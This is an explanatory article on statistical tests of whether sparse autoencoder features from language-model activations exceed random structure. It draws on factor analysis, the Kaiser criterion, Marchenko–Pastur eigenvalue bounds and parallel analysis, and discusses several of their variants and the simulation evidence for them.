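# Testing whether features learned from neural network activations exceed what random structure produces

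## What does it mean for a learned feature to exceed chance?

Sparse autoencoders have extracted tens of thousands of "features" from the activations of language models, and many of them look meaningful. However, a sparse autoencoder also returns features when it is given random numbers. The same is true of factor analysis, a related family of statistical methods that explain the correlations among many measurements by a small number of unobserved variables. A feature or factor is therefore evidence of structure only if it exceeds what the same method returns from suitable random data.

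### Test scores, components and factors

Suppose n people take p tests. Their scores fill a table with one row per person and one column per test. The correlation matrix condenses this table into p rows and p columns. Each entry is the correlation between two tests across all the people, and the diagonal entries are ones because every test correlates perfectly with itself.

*Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, a chapter of the Personality Project's online psychometrics textbook, gives an artificial example with six tests. It assigns them the numbers 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and sets the correlation of each pair to the product of their numbers, so the first two tests correlate at 0.72 and the last two at 0.20. Principal component analysis finds weighted sums of the tests, called components, whose squared weights add up to one. The first component is the weighted sum that varies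 most from person to person, and each later component is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier components. The variance of each component is an eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. The textbook chapter *Exploratory Factor Analysis* derives that the eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the tests, which equals the number of tests, p, because each standardized test has a variance of one. Here the eigenvalues are 3.16, 0.82, 0.72, 0.59, 0.44 and 0.26, which add up to six apart from rounding, and the first component accounts for a little over half of the variance.

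A component is only a summary of the measured scores. A factor is a supposed cause of them. In the common factor model, as Dobriban (2019), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, sets it out, the scores of one person are

x = Λη + ε

Here x lists the person's p test scores, and η lists their values on r unobserved factors, such as skills. The table Λ contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor, and ε is the part of each score specific to that test, including measurement error. The covariance matrix of the scores is then ΛΨΛᵀ + Φ, where Ψ is the covariance matrix of the factors and Φ is that of ε. Because Φ is diagonal, it adds to the variance of each test but not to the covariance between tests, so any correlation between two different tests has to come from the factors.

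Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, warn against treating principal component analysis and factor analysis as interchangeable, because a component mixes the variance that tests share with the variance unique to each. In the six-test case, factor analysis recovers the original numbers from 0.9 to 0.4 exactly. Because of this mixing, the loadings on the first principal component are 0.88, 0.83, 0.77, 0.69, 0.60 and 0.50, slightly too low for the strongest test and too high for the other five.

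### Rotation

With two or more factors, many different sets of loadings fit the same correlations. If the factors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one, the shared part of the covariance is ΛΛᵀ, where Λ is the matrix of loadings. Replacing Λ with ΛT, where T is a rotation matrix, gives ΛTTᵀΛᵀ, which equals ΛΛᵀ because TTᵀ is the identity matrix.

Rotating factors can change their interpretation without changing how well they fit the data, as a two-factor example in the Personality Project chapter shows. One test loads 0.9 on factor A and zero on factor B, another loads 0.8 and zero, and a third loads zero and 0.8. After a 45-degree rotation, their loadings are about (0.64, 0.64), (0.57, 0.57) and (−0.57, 0.57). The correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings. Both before and after the rotation, it is 0.72 between the first two tests and zero between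 either of them and the third. But the factors, which first looked like two separate abilities, now look like one ability that helps on some tests and hurts on others, and another that helps on all of them. The chapter also gives a real example with eight body measurements. Before rotation, the factors look like overall size and a contrast between height and width. After a rotation of about 33 degrees, they look like "lankiness" and "stockiness", and the fit is identical.

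Researchers usually choose a rotation by convention. The most common choice, varimax, picks the rotation that gives each factor a few large loadings and many small ones. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) proves that varimax can recover the actual factors if their values are leptokurtic, meaning heavier-tailed than a Gaussian distribution. This contradicts the conventional view that varimax only makes the factors easier to read and infers nothing about which factors are the true ones. Sparse factors, which are zero for most people and large for a few, are leptokurtic. Varimax can recover them because two independent sparse factors form a cross in a scatter plot, with arms that mark the axes, whereas two independent Gaussian factors of equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle.

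### The same table for a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a vector of numbers. A researcher can stack these vectors into a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each activation has 2,304 coordinates, and the training text had 500 million tokens.

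Each column in a table of test scores has a meaning because somebody wrote the test, but a coordinate of an activation often has none. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that for some representations, one could apply a random invertible linear map to the activations, undo it in the weights that follow, and have a model that behaves identically with entirely different coordinates. They count the transformer's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, among these representations. Any meaningful directions therefore have to be found, as factors are in factor analysis.

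The other difference is the number of things to find. Factor analysts normally look for fewer factors than tests, while interpretability researchers expect more features than coordinates, which is called superposition. Superposition is possible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in an n-dimensional space grows exponentially with n, even though only n directions can be exactly perpendicular. However, because the directions overlap slightly, a reading along one also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active. Sparse features, which are rarely active, seldom interfere in this way. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was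 absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example: three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with value 1, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers all three values exactly. But if all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel and the activation is the same as when none is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

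### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on activations to undo superposition. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) were among the first to apply one to a language model, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They assumed that each activation is a sum of a few vectors from a large, unknown set, and trained the SAE to find that set.

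The SAE first encodes the activation x. Each unit of the SAE, called a latent, has its own encoder vector. The SAE takes the dot product of x with this vector and adds a constant. A sparsity rule then sets most of the results to zero. The simplest rule, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. JumpReLU sets to zero every value below a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each latent. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU for a set of SAEs on the Qwen3 models. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero. The result is a list z of latent values, nearly all of them zero.

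The decoder rebuilds the activation from this list. Each latent j has a decoder direction dⱼ, a vector with as many coordinates as the activation, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of zⱼdⱼ over all latents, plus a constant vector. When people speak of an SAE feature as a direction, they usually mean dⱼ. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss, in the standard version

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

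averaged over tokens. The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other is the sum of the absolute latent values times a constant λ, and a larger λ buys sparser lists at the cost of a worse reconstruction. One detail keeps this honest: Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of the dictionary vectors, since otherwise the SAE could shrink the penalty by making z smaller and the vectors longer, with no gain in sparsity. JumpReLU SAEs penalize the number of nonzero latents directly.

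L0 is the average number of features active per token. Researchers report it together with explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared error of always guessing the mean activation. An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the mean.

In the Gemma-2-2B configuration of Korznikov and colleagues, the SAE has 73,728 latents, 32 for every coordinate, and about 340 million encoder and decoder weights. At an L0 of 160, roughly one latent in 460 is active on a given token, and a JumpReLU SAE reaches an explained variance of 0.85. The SAE therefore compresses the activations well, but its directions may not correspond to anything in the network. A comparison with chance is meant to test whether they do.

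### A test against chance

Such a test starts from a null model, a recipe for random data that keeps some properties of the real data and destroys the one under test. Shuffling each column of a score table separately, for example, keeps the distribution of scores on every test and destroys the correlations between tests. The researcher also needs a statistic, a single number that one can compute in the same way on real and random data. After drawing B random tables, the researcher counts the number b whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one. The p-value is

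p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

Suppose that the largest eigenvalue of a real table is 1.6, and that among 99 shuffled copies three have a largest eigenvalue of 1.6 or more. Then p = 4/100 = 0.04. If none of the copies had reached 1.6, p would have been 0.01. (Parallel analysis, the standard way to choose a number of factors, compares real and random eigenvalues in this manner one after another.)

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows why the added ones matter. If the null model is true, the real table is one more draw from it and is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the probability that it lands in the top four is exactly 4/100. The simpler formula b/B gives a value that is slightly too small, and it gives zero when b is zero, which no finite number of draws can justify. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the proof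 and the conditions. Roughly, the formula is exact when the shuffles are distinct from one another and from the original, and slightly conservative when shuffles can repeat.

The error becomes serious when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 permutations each. Under b/B, about 30 genes will have a p-value of zero even if no gene has any effect, and correcting for multiple testing leaves those zeros unchanged. In a dictionary of 73,728 latents with 99 random draws per latent, around 737 latents would reach the minimum p-value of 0.01 by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, would require about 1.5 million draws per latent. If every draw requires training another SAE, which took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one processor, that many draws would be infeasible, and even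 99 would take about seven weeks on that processor.

A small p-value is evidence against the null model, but it does not confirm any particular alternative. Rejecting the shuffled-column model for activations would show that the coordinates are correlated, which nobody doubts, so what a rejection tells us depends on how much ordinary structure the random reference keeps.

### Counting dimensions and identifying directions

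Showing that a certain number of dimensions rise above noise does not show that any particular direction is a real unit. In the two-factor example, given enough people, the two largest eigenvalues would clearly exceed those of shuffled tables however the researcher had rotated the loadings, because rotation does not change the correlation matrix. The test therefore supports a plane of shared variation, but not any particular choice of axes within it. Dobriban makes the general point that the parameters of the factor model are not unique, while the number of large factors becomes well defined as the table grows.

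In an example that Elhage and colleagues use for another purpose, "cat" and "car" seem to be two features, whereas "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures. With suitable scaling, rotating one pair by 45 degrees gives the other. Both pairs span the same plane, so no count of dimensions can distinguish them.

Superposition widens the gap. If the features in the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees are independent and have equal variance, the activations vary equally along every line in the plane. The covariance matrix therefore can't identify the feature directions, and counting dimensions gives two even though there are three features. In Gemma-2-2B, there are at most 2,304 eigenvalues to test, compared with 73,728 decoder directions.

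Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction in their scale of claims about features. One can often read a feature's value accurately from an activation without having identified the feature's direction. Identifying the direction means recovering it from samples of activations, up to order, sign and scale, and this requires extra assumptions, usually sparsity. The varimax result gives some reason for optimism about relying on sparsity, but it concerns factors that do not outnumber the measured variables. Existing guarantees for SAEs hold under specific models of how activations arise, so anyone who relies on them has to show that a trained network satisfies those models. Whether the network uses the direction in its computation is a separate claim, and testing it requires changing the feature and observing what happens to the output.

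It is also unclear what a "real unit" would be. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, which is too broad, or as a property that people can understand, which would exclude anything a network has discovered that people have not. They leaned towards defining it as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, but admitted that this is slightly circular. A readable description of a latent is direct evidence that it is a feature under the second definition, but only indirect evidence under the third.

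## Why did the "eigenvalue above one" rule keep too many factors?

The Kaiser criterion keeps every component whose eigenvalue is above one. If the tests were unrelated and the sample infinitely large, every eigenvalue would equal one. The rule rests on a correct theorem about populations, but psychologists apply it to samples, where chance alone puts about half of the eigenvalues of unrelated tests above one.

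### Guttman's lower bound

Guttman (1954), in *Some Necessary Conditions for Common-Factor Analysis*, asked how few factors could account for a given correlation matrix R. Subtracting the unique variance of each test, a diagonal matrix U², leaves the part of R due to the factors. The smallest possible number of factors, r, is the lowest rank that R − U² can have while remaining a valid covariance matrix. Guttman proved that r is at least as large as the number of eigenvalues of R above one. (He also counted eigenvalues of exactly one, which makes a difference only if some test shares no variance with the others.)

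If there are r factors, at most r eigenvalues can exceed one. Some mixture of the first r + 1 components cancels out every factor, because cancelling r factors imposes only r conditions on r + 1 weights. If the mixture is scaled so that its squared weights on the tests add up to one, its variance is at most one, because it comes entirely from the unique parts of the tests. But any mixture of these components scaled this way varies at least as much as the last of them, so the last component's eigenvalue can't exceed one.

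The number of factors can be larger than the bound. *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion* (Braeken and van Assen, 2017) derives the population eigenvalues for groups of tests that each measure one of several correlated factors. If two factors correlate at 0.8 and each has three tests with loadings of 0.7, the formula gives eigenvalues of 3.16, 0.80 and four of 0.51, so only one is above one despite there being two factors. With three tests per factor, this happens whenever the two factors correlate above two thirds, however high the loadings are.

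Fan, Guo and Zheng (2019), in *Estimating Number of Factors by Adjusted Eigenvalues Thresholding*, prove that the bound is exact if there are enough variables and every factor is strong enough relative to the others. They checked this on population matrices with 5 or 10 factors, 50 or 100 variables and randomly chosen loadings, and the number of eigenvalues above one equaled the number of factors every time.

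### Kaiser's reasons and Cliff's objection

In 1960, the psychologist Henry Kaiser turned the bound into a rule for choosing the number of factors. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, trace the rule to two arguments, one of which was Guttman's theorem. Guttman had proved three bounds, and Kaiser settled on the weakest. He had tried one of the stronger two, but it almost always required more than half as many factors as there were tests, which he called "not a very delightful result".

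The other argument concerned reliability, the proportion of a score's variance that would recur on an equivalent test. Psychologists often estimate it with coefficient alpha, which compares the variance of a total score with the variances of its parts. In a component, the weighted tests have variances that add up to one, and their total has variance λ, the eigenvalue. Anything beyond one comes from covariance between the tests, and alpha is

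α = p/(p − 1) × (1 − 1/λ)

This is positive exactly when λ is above one. In the example with two factors that correlate at 0.8, alpha is 0.82 for the first component and about −0.29 for the second. Kaiser concluded that components below one have no positive reliability. Textbooks often add the more intuitive argument that such a component varies less than a single test and so is hardly worth keeping.

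Norman Cliff disputed the reliability argument in 1988. According to Kaiser's *On Cliff's Formula, the Kaiser-Guttman Rule, and the Number of Factors* (1992), Cliff called it "the result of a misapplication of the formula for internal consistency reliability". Alpha treats whatever the tests do not share as error. Cliff counted only the measurement error within each test, and on that premise small components can be very reliable. If each of the six tests in the same example has a reliability of 0.9 and their errors are independent, every component has an error variance of 0.1. The second component has a total variance of 0.80, so its reliability is 1 − 0.1/0.80, or about 0.88.

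Kaiser replied that both formulas are correct on their own premises, but that Cliff's gives absurd results as a rule for counting factors. If the tests contained no measurement error, as is nearly true of physical measurements, every component would be perfectly reliable and Cliff's rule would keep them all. This is a good reason not to count factors with Cliff's formula, but it doesn't justify using Kaiser's. Reliability is the wrong property for deciding how many factors there are, because a component can reliably measure something that only one test measures, and then it isn't a common factor.

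Preacher and MacCallum also object to how researchers use Guttman's theorem. The proof applies to a population matrix that the factor model fits exactly, whereas researchers have a sample and a model that fits roughly. Many researchers also mistake the theorem's lower bound on the number of factors for the actual number. That error alone would make them keep too few, so it can't explain why the rule usually keeps too many.

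### How sampling spreads the eigenvalues

Suppose 20 tests are uncorrelated in the population. Their population correlation matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so all 20 eigenvalues are exactly one and the rule correctly keeps no factors. In a sample of 100 people, however, the correlations typically differ from zero by about 0.1. Principal component analysis uses these chance correlations to find weighted sums of the tests that vary more than a single test. The eigenvalues still add up to 20, so some rise above one while others fall below it, and the rule keeps every factor whose eigenvalue is above one.

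The Marchenko–Pastur law describes how far they spread. For independent variables in a large table, the sample eigenvalues lie almost entirely between

(1 − √(p/n))² and (1 + √(p/n))²

Here p/n is 0.2, so the range is 0.31 to 2.09. The upper end, called the Marchenko–Pastur edge, is roughly the largest eigenvalue that noise alone produces. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, about 45% of the eigenvalues are above one, so the Kaiser criterion would keep around nine components from data that contain no factors.

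The law is exact only in the limit as both p and n grow, but it is a good approximation even for quite small tables. Braeken and van Assen simulated 1,000 data sets, each with ten independent variables and 300 people, and the average eigenvalues were almost identical to the predicted ones.

Testing more people does not solve the problem. Akama and Husnaqilati (2022), in *A Dichotomous Behavior of Guttman-Kaiser Criterion from Equi-Correlated Normal Population*, prove that for independent variables, the share of eigenvalues above one rises towards a half as the number of people grows relative to the number of variables. With 10,000 people and 20 tests, the upper edge of the noise eigenvalues falls to 1.09, but about ten noise components still have eigenvalues slightly above one. If there are at least four times as many variables as people, the rule keeps every component with a nonzero eigenvalue.

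A larger sample does help if all the tests share a factor. Akama and Husnaqilati consider tests in which every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The first component takes up most of the shared variance, and the remaining eigenvalues spread around 1 − ρ, with an upper edge of (1 − ρ)(1 + √(p/n))². With 20 tests, 100 people and correlations of 0.3, the edge is 1.47, and the rule keeps about four noise components along with the real one. With more than about 525 people, the edge is below one and the rule keeps only the real one.

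This result explains some conflicting experiences with the rule that Kaiser reported in 1992. Lloyd Humphreys had told him that it keeps too many factors when there are many tests with low correlations, while Ledyard Tucker had told him that it keeps too few when there are few tests with a very clear structure. Kaiser thought that the rule often agreed with expert judgement, and that when it failed, it was about equally likely to keep too many factors or too few. Simulations, in which the correct number of factors is known, have given less favourable results.

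### Simulation evidence

The best-known comparison is by William Zwick and Wayne Velicer, published in 1986. They constructed 48 population correlation matrices with known numbers of components, varying features such as the number of tests and the strength of the loadings, and drew five sample matrices from each at two sample sizes, 480 in total. They then applied five rules:

- the Kaiser criterion
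- Bartlett's chi-squared test, which keeps components until the remaining eigenvalues no longer differ significantly
- Cattell's scree test, in which the researcher plots the eigenvalues in order and looks for the point where the steep drop ends
- Velicer's minimum average partial (MAP) method, which removes components one at a time and stops when the average squared correlation left between the tests is lowest
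- parallel analysis, which uses the eigenvalues of random data as thresholds.

Lance and colleagues report that the Kaiser criterion consistently kept too many components and never too few. Parallel analysis and MAP were the most accurate overall, and the scree test did better than Bartlett's test. In 2000, Velicer, Eaton and Fava compared the Kaiser criterion with six versions of parallel analysis and three of MAP, and found it the least accurate and the most variable. *Impact of different conditions on accuracy of five rules for principal components* describes a larger study of 138,000 simulations across 690 combinations of conditions. The Kaiser criterion again did worst, although all five rules worked properly when conditions were favourable.

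Ruengvirayudh and Brooks (2022), in *Sample Size for Parallel Analysis and Not-So-Common Criteria for Dimensions*, used real answers instead of artificial data. From the results of about 400,000 Thai students in a national examination, they chose nine mathematics questions that formed a single factor in the full data. They then drew 1,500 samples of students at each of ten sample sizes. With 100 students, the Kaiser criterion kept 2.79 dimensions on average, compared with 1.14 for parallel analysis and 1.01 for MAP. With 1,000 students, the Kaiser average fell to 1.19, close to the single factor in the full data.

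They also tried other fixed cutoffs. A cutoff of 1.4 kept an average of 1.16 dimensions with 100 students and exactly one with 300 or more. A cutoff of 0.7, which an earlier author had recommended, kept more than five dimensions at every sample size, and the number increased with sample size. The higher cutoff worked well here, but no fixed number can work for every table because the noise edge depends on p/n. With 20 unrelated tests and 100 people, a cutoff of 1.4 would keep some noise components.

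Braeken and van Assen simulated correlated scales of three to five questions each, and in some of these conditions the Kaiser criterion was more accurate than parallel analysis. Its low threshold, which let noise through in other conditions, allowed it to keep factors that were real but weak.

### Why researchers kept using it

The Kaiser criterion is easy to apply, and Lance and colleagues point out that major statistics packages made it the default while evidence against it was accumulating. Parallel analysis required simulations, and for a long time standard commercial packages did not have it built in. The eigenvalue-above-one rule was also part of a popular bundle nicknamed "Little Jiffy", along with principal component analysis and varimax rotation.

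The rule remained common in published work. In 142 factor analyses from two management journals in the 1990s, 25.4% relied on the Kaiser criterion alone, and another survey of 371 studies found that 15.4% did. Lance and colleagues examined 22 articles that cited Kaiser's 1960 paper and found that 19 cited it in support of the rule, while only three mentioned its shortcomings. TIBCO's software manual *Basic Idea of Factor Analysis as a Data Reduction Method* presents the criterion as probably the most widely used and includes it among guidelines that "seem to yield the best results".

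McArdle (2016) recalls the example John Horn used to introduce parallel analysis in 1965, which had 65 variables and 297 people. Sixteen components had eigenvalues above one, but only nine had eigenvalues larger than those from random data.

### The Empirical Kaiser Criterion

Fan and colleagues fix the rule by correcting the large sample eigenvalues for their upward bias and then keeping those above 1 + √(p/(n − 1)). For p = 20 tests and n = 100 people, this threshold is 1.45, which is lower than the edge of 2.09 because it applies to the corrected values. They also prove that if the weakest factor's population eigenvalue is below this threshold, there are cases in which no method that uses only the sample eigenvalues can reliably count the factors.

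Braeken and van Assen's Empirical Kaiser Criterion needs no bias correction and no simulation. It gives each observed eigenvalue its own threshold. If l₁, l₂ and so on are the observed eigenvalues in descending order, the threshold for number j is the larger of one and

(p − l₁ − … − lⱼ₋₁)/(p − j + 1) × (1 + √(p/n))²

The right-hand factor is the Marchenko–Pastur edge, which corrects for sample size. The fraction is the average variance left for each remaining component, and it corrects for large earlier eigenvalues. The researcher keeps components in order until one does not exceed its threshold.

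For 20 tests and 100 people, the first threshold is 2.09. Suppose the first observed eigenvalue is 8. The other 19 components then share a variance of 12, an average of 0.63, so the second threshold is 0.63 × 2.09, or 1.32. If the second eigenvalue is 1.5, it passes, and the third threshold is 1.22. A third eigenvalue of 1.1 fails, so the researcher keeps two components. The plain Kaiser criterion would have kept the third as well.

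The correction for earlier eigenvalues is the main difference from parallel analysis, which takes all its thresholds from data with no factors. A strong first factor leaves less variance for everything after it, so a real second factor may have a smaller eigenvalue than the second component of pure noise. Braeken and van Assen give an example with four factors that correlate at 0.6, five questions per factor and 200 people. Their criterion kept all four factors, and parallel analysis kept one.

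The minimum threshold of one has a different purpose, which is to limit how many components the formula keeps in very large samples. In such samples the edge approaches one, and without the minimum the formula would keep any component larger than the average of those remaining. In the population version of the four-factor example, 14 components meet that condition, partly because some pairs of questions overlap for reasons other than the factors. Braeken and van Assen also justify the minimum with Kaiser's reliability argument, which is weaker support because of Cliff's objection.

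They tested the criterion on 2,500 simulated data sets per condition and set parallel analysis to use the 95th percentile of random eigenvalues. The table gives the average share of data sets in which each method found the right number of factors.

| Simulated structure | Conditions | Empirical Kaiser Criterion | Parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No factors | 15 | 97% | 95% |
| One factor | 42 | 97.8% | 99.8% |
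| Two to five uncorrelated factors | 144 | 98% | 99% |
| Two to five correlated factors | 407 | 95% | 83% |

The comparison somewhat favours the new Empirical Kaiser Criterion. The rows with factors include only scales of acceptable quality, and the last two rows include only conditions in which the criterion's formula predicted success. In 12 other conditions with acceptable scales and uncorrelated factors, all with just 100 people, parallel analysis was right 72% of the time and the new criterion 67%. The new criterion's accuracy also fell to between 82% and 87% in two conditions with more questions than people.

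The Empirical Kaiser Criterion has a large advantage over parallel analysis when factors are correlated and each has few questions. With 500 people and three factors that correlate at 0.5, each with three questions, it found the correct number of factors 97% of the time, compared with 17% for parallel analysis. However, its minimum eigenvalue of one can exclude real factors. Its accuracy was 80% or lower in 23 of the 407 conditions with correlated factors, all with three questions per factor. Removing the minimum reduced that number to three.

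Braeken and van Assen also applied both methods to a 16-item questionnaire on guilt and shame. Earlier analyses had suggested that it measures four closely related traits. Parallel analysis found two factors in each of two samples. The Empirical Kaiser Criterion found four in a sample of 225 people but only three in a sample of 862, where the fourth eigenvalue was 0.981.

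## How does parallel analysis use random data to set a threshold?

Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, replaces the Kaiser criterion's fixed eigenvalue cutoff of one with cutoffs from random data. The eigenvalues of random tables show how large a component can become by chance in a table of a given size. McArdle explains that "parallel" means the random tables have the same numbers of people and tests as the real one. Humphreys and Ilgen introduced the name in 1969, according to *A Comparison of Ten Methods for Determining the Number of Factors* (Pearson, Mundfrom and Piccone, 2013).

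### Horn's procedure

For a real table with n people and p tests, the steps are:

1. Compute the correlation matrix of the real table and list its p eigenvalues from largest to smallest.
2. Fill a new table of n rows and p columns with independent random numbers from a normal distribution, and list its eigenvalues in the same way.
3. Repeat step 2 many times.
4. Average the largest eigenvalues of all the random tables, then the second largest, and so on. These p averages are the thresholds.
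5. Compare the largest real eigenvalue with the first threshold, the second largest with the second threshold, and so on. Keep components until one does not exceed its threshold.

Dinno (2009), in *Implementing Horn's parallel analysis for principal component analysis and factor analysis*, describes an equivalent form that adjusts the real eigenvalues instead. The amount by which a random average differs from one is an estimate of the bias due to sampling. If lⱼ is the real eigenvalue number j and mⱼ is the average of the random ones in that position, the adjusted eigenvalue is

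lⱼ − (mⱼ − 1)

The researcher keeps components as long as this value is above one, which happens exactly when lⱼ is larger than mⱼ. Parallel analysis is therefore the Kaiser criterion with a correction for sample size.

Dinno applies the procedure to a simulated table with 250 people and 20 variables. Four components account for half of the total variance, and the rest is noise specific to each variable. These are the first five eigenvalues, with averages from 600 random tables:

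| Component | Real eigenvalue | Average random eigenvalue | Adjusted eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.012 | 1.515 | 4.497 |
| 2 | 4.151 | 1.454 | 3.697 |
| 3 | 2.827 | 1.373 | 2.454 |
| 4 | 1.660 | 1.248 | 1.412 |
| 5 | 1.074 | 1.213 | 0.861 |

The Kaiser criterion keeps five components because the fifth real eigenvalue is above one and the sixth is only 0.690. Parallel analysis keeps the correct four because the fifth real eigenvalue is below 1.213, the average fifth eigenvalue of random tables this size.

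Parallel analysis sets a lower threshold for each successive component, whereas the Marchenko–Pastur edge is a single cutoff for the whole table, here 1.65. The fourth component's eigenvalue only just exceeds that cutoff but clearly exceeds the average eigenvalue from random data at the same position.

### Evidence on the variants

Later researchers have changed almost every step of the procedure. Lim and Jahng's *Determining the Number of Factors Using Parallel Analysis and Its Recent Variants* (2019) compares 13 versions on the same simulated data. The data sets had one, two, four or six factors, with four, six or eight tests per factor and 100 to 900 people. Loadings were low (0.3 to 0.5) or high (0.5 to 0.7), and correlations between factors were weak (0 to 0.3) or strong (0.3 to 0.6). Scores were continuous, in four ordered categories, or binary, and some were skewed.

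Half of the conditions also included what Lim and Jahng call population error. These conditions had three minor factors for every main one, which produced small correlations that the main factors could not explain. Real data probably contain similar correlations, since a small set of factors is unlikely to explain test scores perfectly. There were 420 conditions for each type of score and 100 tables per condition, for a total of 126,000 tables. The percentages given below from this simulation are for continuous scores unless stated otherwise.

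### The mean or the 95th percentile

Horn's original rule uses the average random eigenvalue as its threshold, which is lenient for the first component. If the tests are unrelated, the largest eigenvalue of the real data is another draw from the distribution of largest random eigenvalues. This distribution is roughly symmetrical, so the draw is above the average about half the time. The rule would therefore find a factor in about half of all tables that have none.

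In 1995, Glorfeld proposed using a high percentile of the random eigenvalues, such as the 95th, instead of the average. This reduces the false-positive rate for the first component to about 5%, which is consistent with the 95% accuracy that parallel analysis achieved on Braeken and van Assen's data without factors. For the first component, this is essentially the p-value test described earlier with a cutoff of 0.05. Estimating an extreme percentile takes more random tables than estimating an average, because only a few of the tables determine it. Dinno mentions 5,000 tables as an example.

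A higher threshold misses more weak factors. Lim and Jahng found that with one factor, the percentile version identified the correct number of factors 94.2% of the time and the average version 89.3%. With several factors, the average version was slightly better, at 65.1% against 63.2%. Its advantage was larger in samples of 100 people (47.2% against 38.6%) and when the factors were strongly correlated (53.6% against 48.5%).

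Other comparisons have not clearly established whether the average or the 95th percentile is the better threshold. *Risky Business*, a study of factor analysis in survey research, cites work by Cho, Li and Bandalos that found no unequivocal support for the 95th percentile. The better choice depends on which mistake matters more. The percentile is preferable for testing whether a table has any structure at all, because it controls false positives. The average is more suitable for a researcher who already expects several factors and wants to avoid missing one.

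### The full or the reduced correlation matrix

Horn's procedure uses the full correlation matrix, in which the ones on the diagonal include each test's unique variance. Humphreys and Ilgen therefore replaced each diagonal value with the test's squared multiple correlation, the proportion of its variance that the other tests can predict. They did the same for the random correlation matrices and compared the eigenvalues as before.

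This seems closer to Guttman's definition of the number of factors, which also removes the unique variance first. However, squared multiple correlations only estimate the shared variance. Timmerman and Lorenzo-Seva pointed out in 2011 that the resulting matrix often has negative eigenvalues, which can't be amounts of variance. They proposed using minimum rank factor analysis, which estimates the shared variance without producing negative eigenvalues.

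Simulation results are mixed on whether the reduced matrix is better. Pearson and colleagues tested both versions on 216,000 samples with one to six factors, four to twelve variables per factor, and 200 or 500 people. The reduced matrix gave the right number of factors 94.3% of the time and the full matrix 80.6%. All of the full matrix's errors were underestimates. It did worst with six factors, four variables per factor, 200 people and a wide range of shared variance among the variables, where it missed 1.8 factors on average. The reduced matrix missed 0.8 in the same condition.

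But *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality* reports that Timmerman and Lorenzo-Seva found the full matrix more accurate. Lim and Jahng's results suggest that the findings disagree because the reduced matrix is better when the factor model is exactly true but much worse when it is only approximately true. With several factors and no minor ones, the reduced matrix with the 95th percentile was right 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.1% for the full matrix. When Lim and Jahng added minor factors, accuracy fell to 22.8% for the reduced matrix but only to 60.3% for the full matrix.

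*Searching for G*, a study of an intelligence test, describes other weaknesses of each version. Using the full matrix tends to suggest a single component when the factors are highly correlated, and using the reduced matrix can give misleading results when loadings are below 0.40.

### Normal random numbers or shuffled columns

A researcher can also make a random table by shuffling each column of the real table separately, instead of drawing normal random numbers. Suppose four people score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on one test and get the same scores on another, so the correlation between the tests is one. If shuffling changes the second column to 3, 1, 4 and 2, the correlation becomes zero. Other shuffles can give positive or negative correlations, and the average over all 24 possible orders is zero.

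Buja and Eyuboglu (1992), in *Remarks on Parallel Analysis*, studied parallel analysis as a permutation method of this kind. The researcher still computes the eigenvalues of each shuffled table and uses their averages or percentiles as thresholds. Shuffling preserves the shape of each test's distribution, including skew, outliers and tied scores, so the researcher doesn't have to model it.

Several authors have argued that the random data should resemble the real data in some respect. In 2004, for instance, Hayton, Allen and Scarpello recommended matching the midpoint, minimum and maximum of the observed scores. Dinno points out that computing correlations standardizes every column, so shifting or rescaling a column can't affect the result, and only the shape of the distribution could matter.

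Dinno's *Exploring the Sensitivity of Horn's Parallel Analysis to the Distributional Form* (2009) tests whether the distribution of the random data affects the results, using part of a large American mental health survey, the National Comorbidity Survey Replication. Changing the normality, mean, variance and range made no difference, so Dinno concluded that researchers can use whichever distribution is easiest to compute. The evidence comes from a single survey, but it fits Braeken and van Assen's point that the Marchenko–Pastur law also approximates the eigenvalues of non-normal variables well.

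Skewed categorical answers are an exception if the researcher uses polychoric correlations, which estimate the correlation between the continuous traits assumed to underlie the categories. The random data then need the same proportion of answers in each category as the real data. *Determining the Number of Attributes in Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling* mentions shuffling the values within each column as a way to do this.

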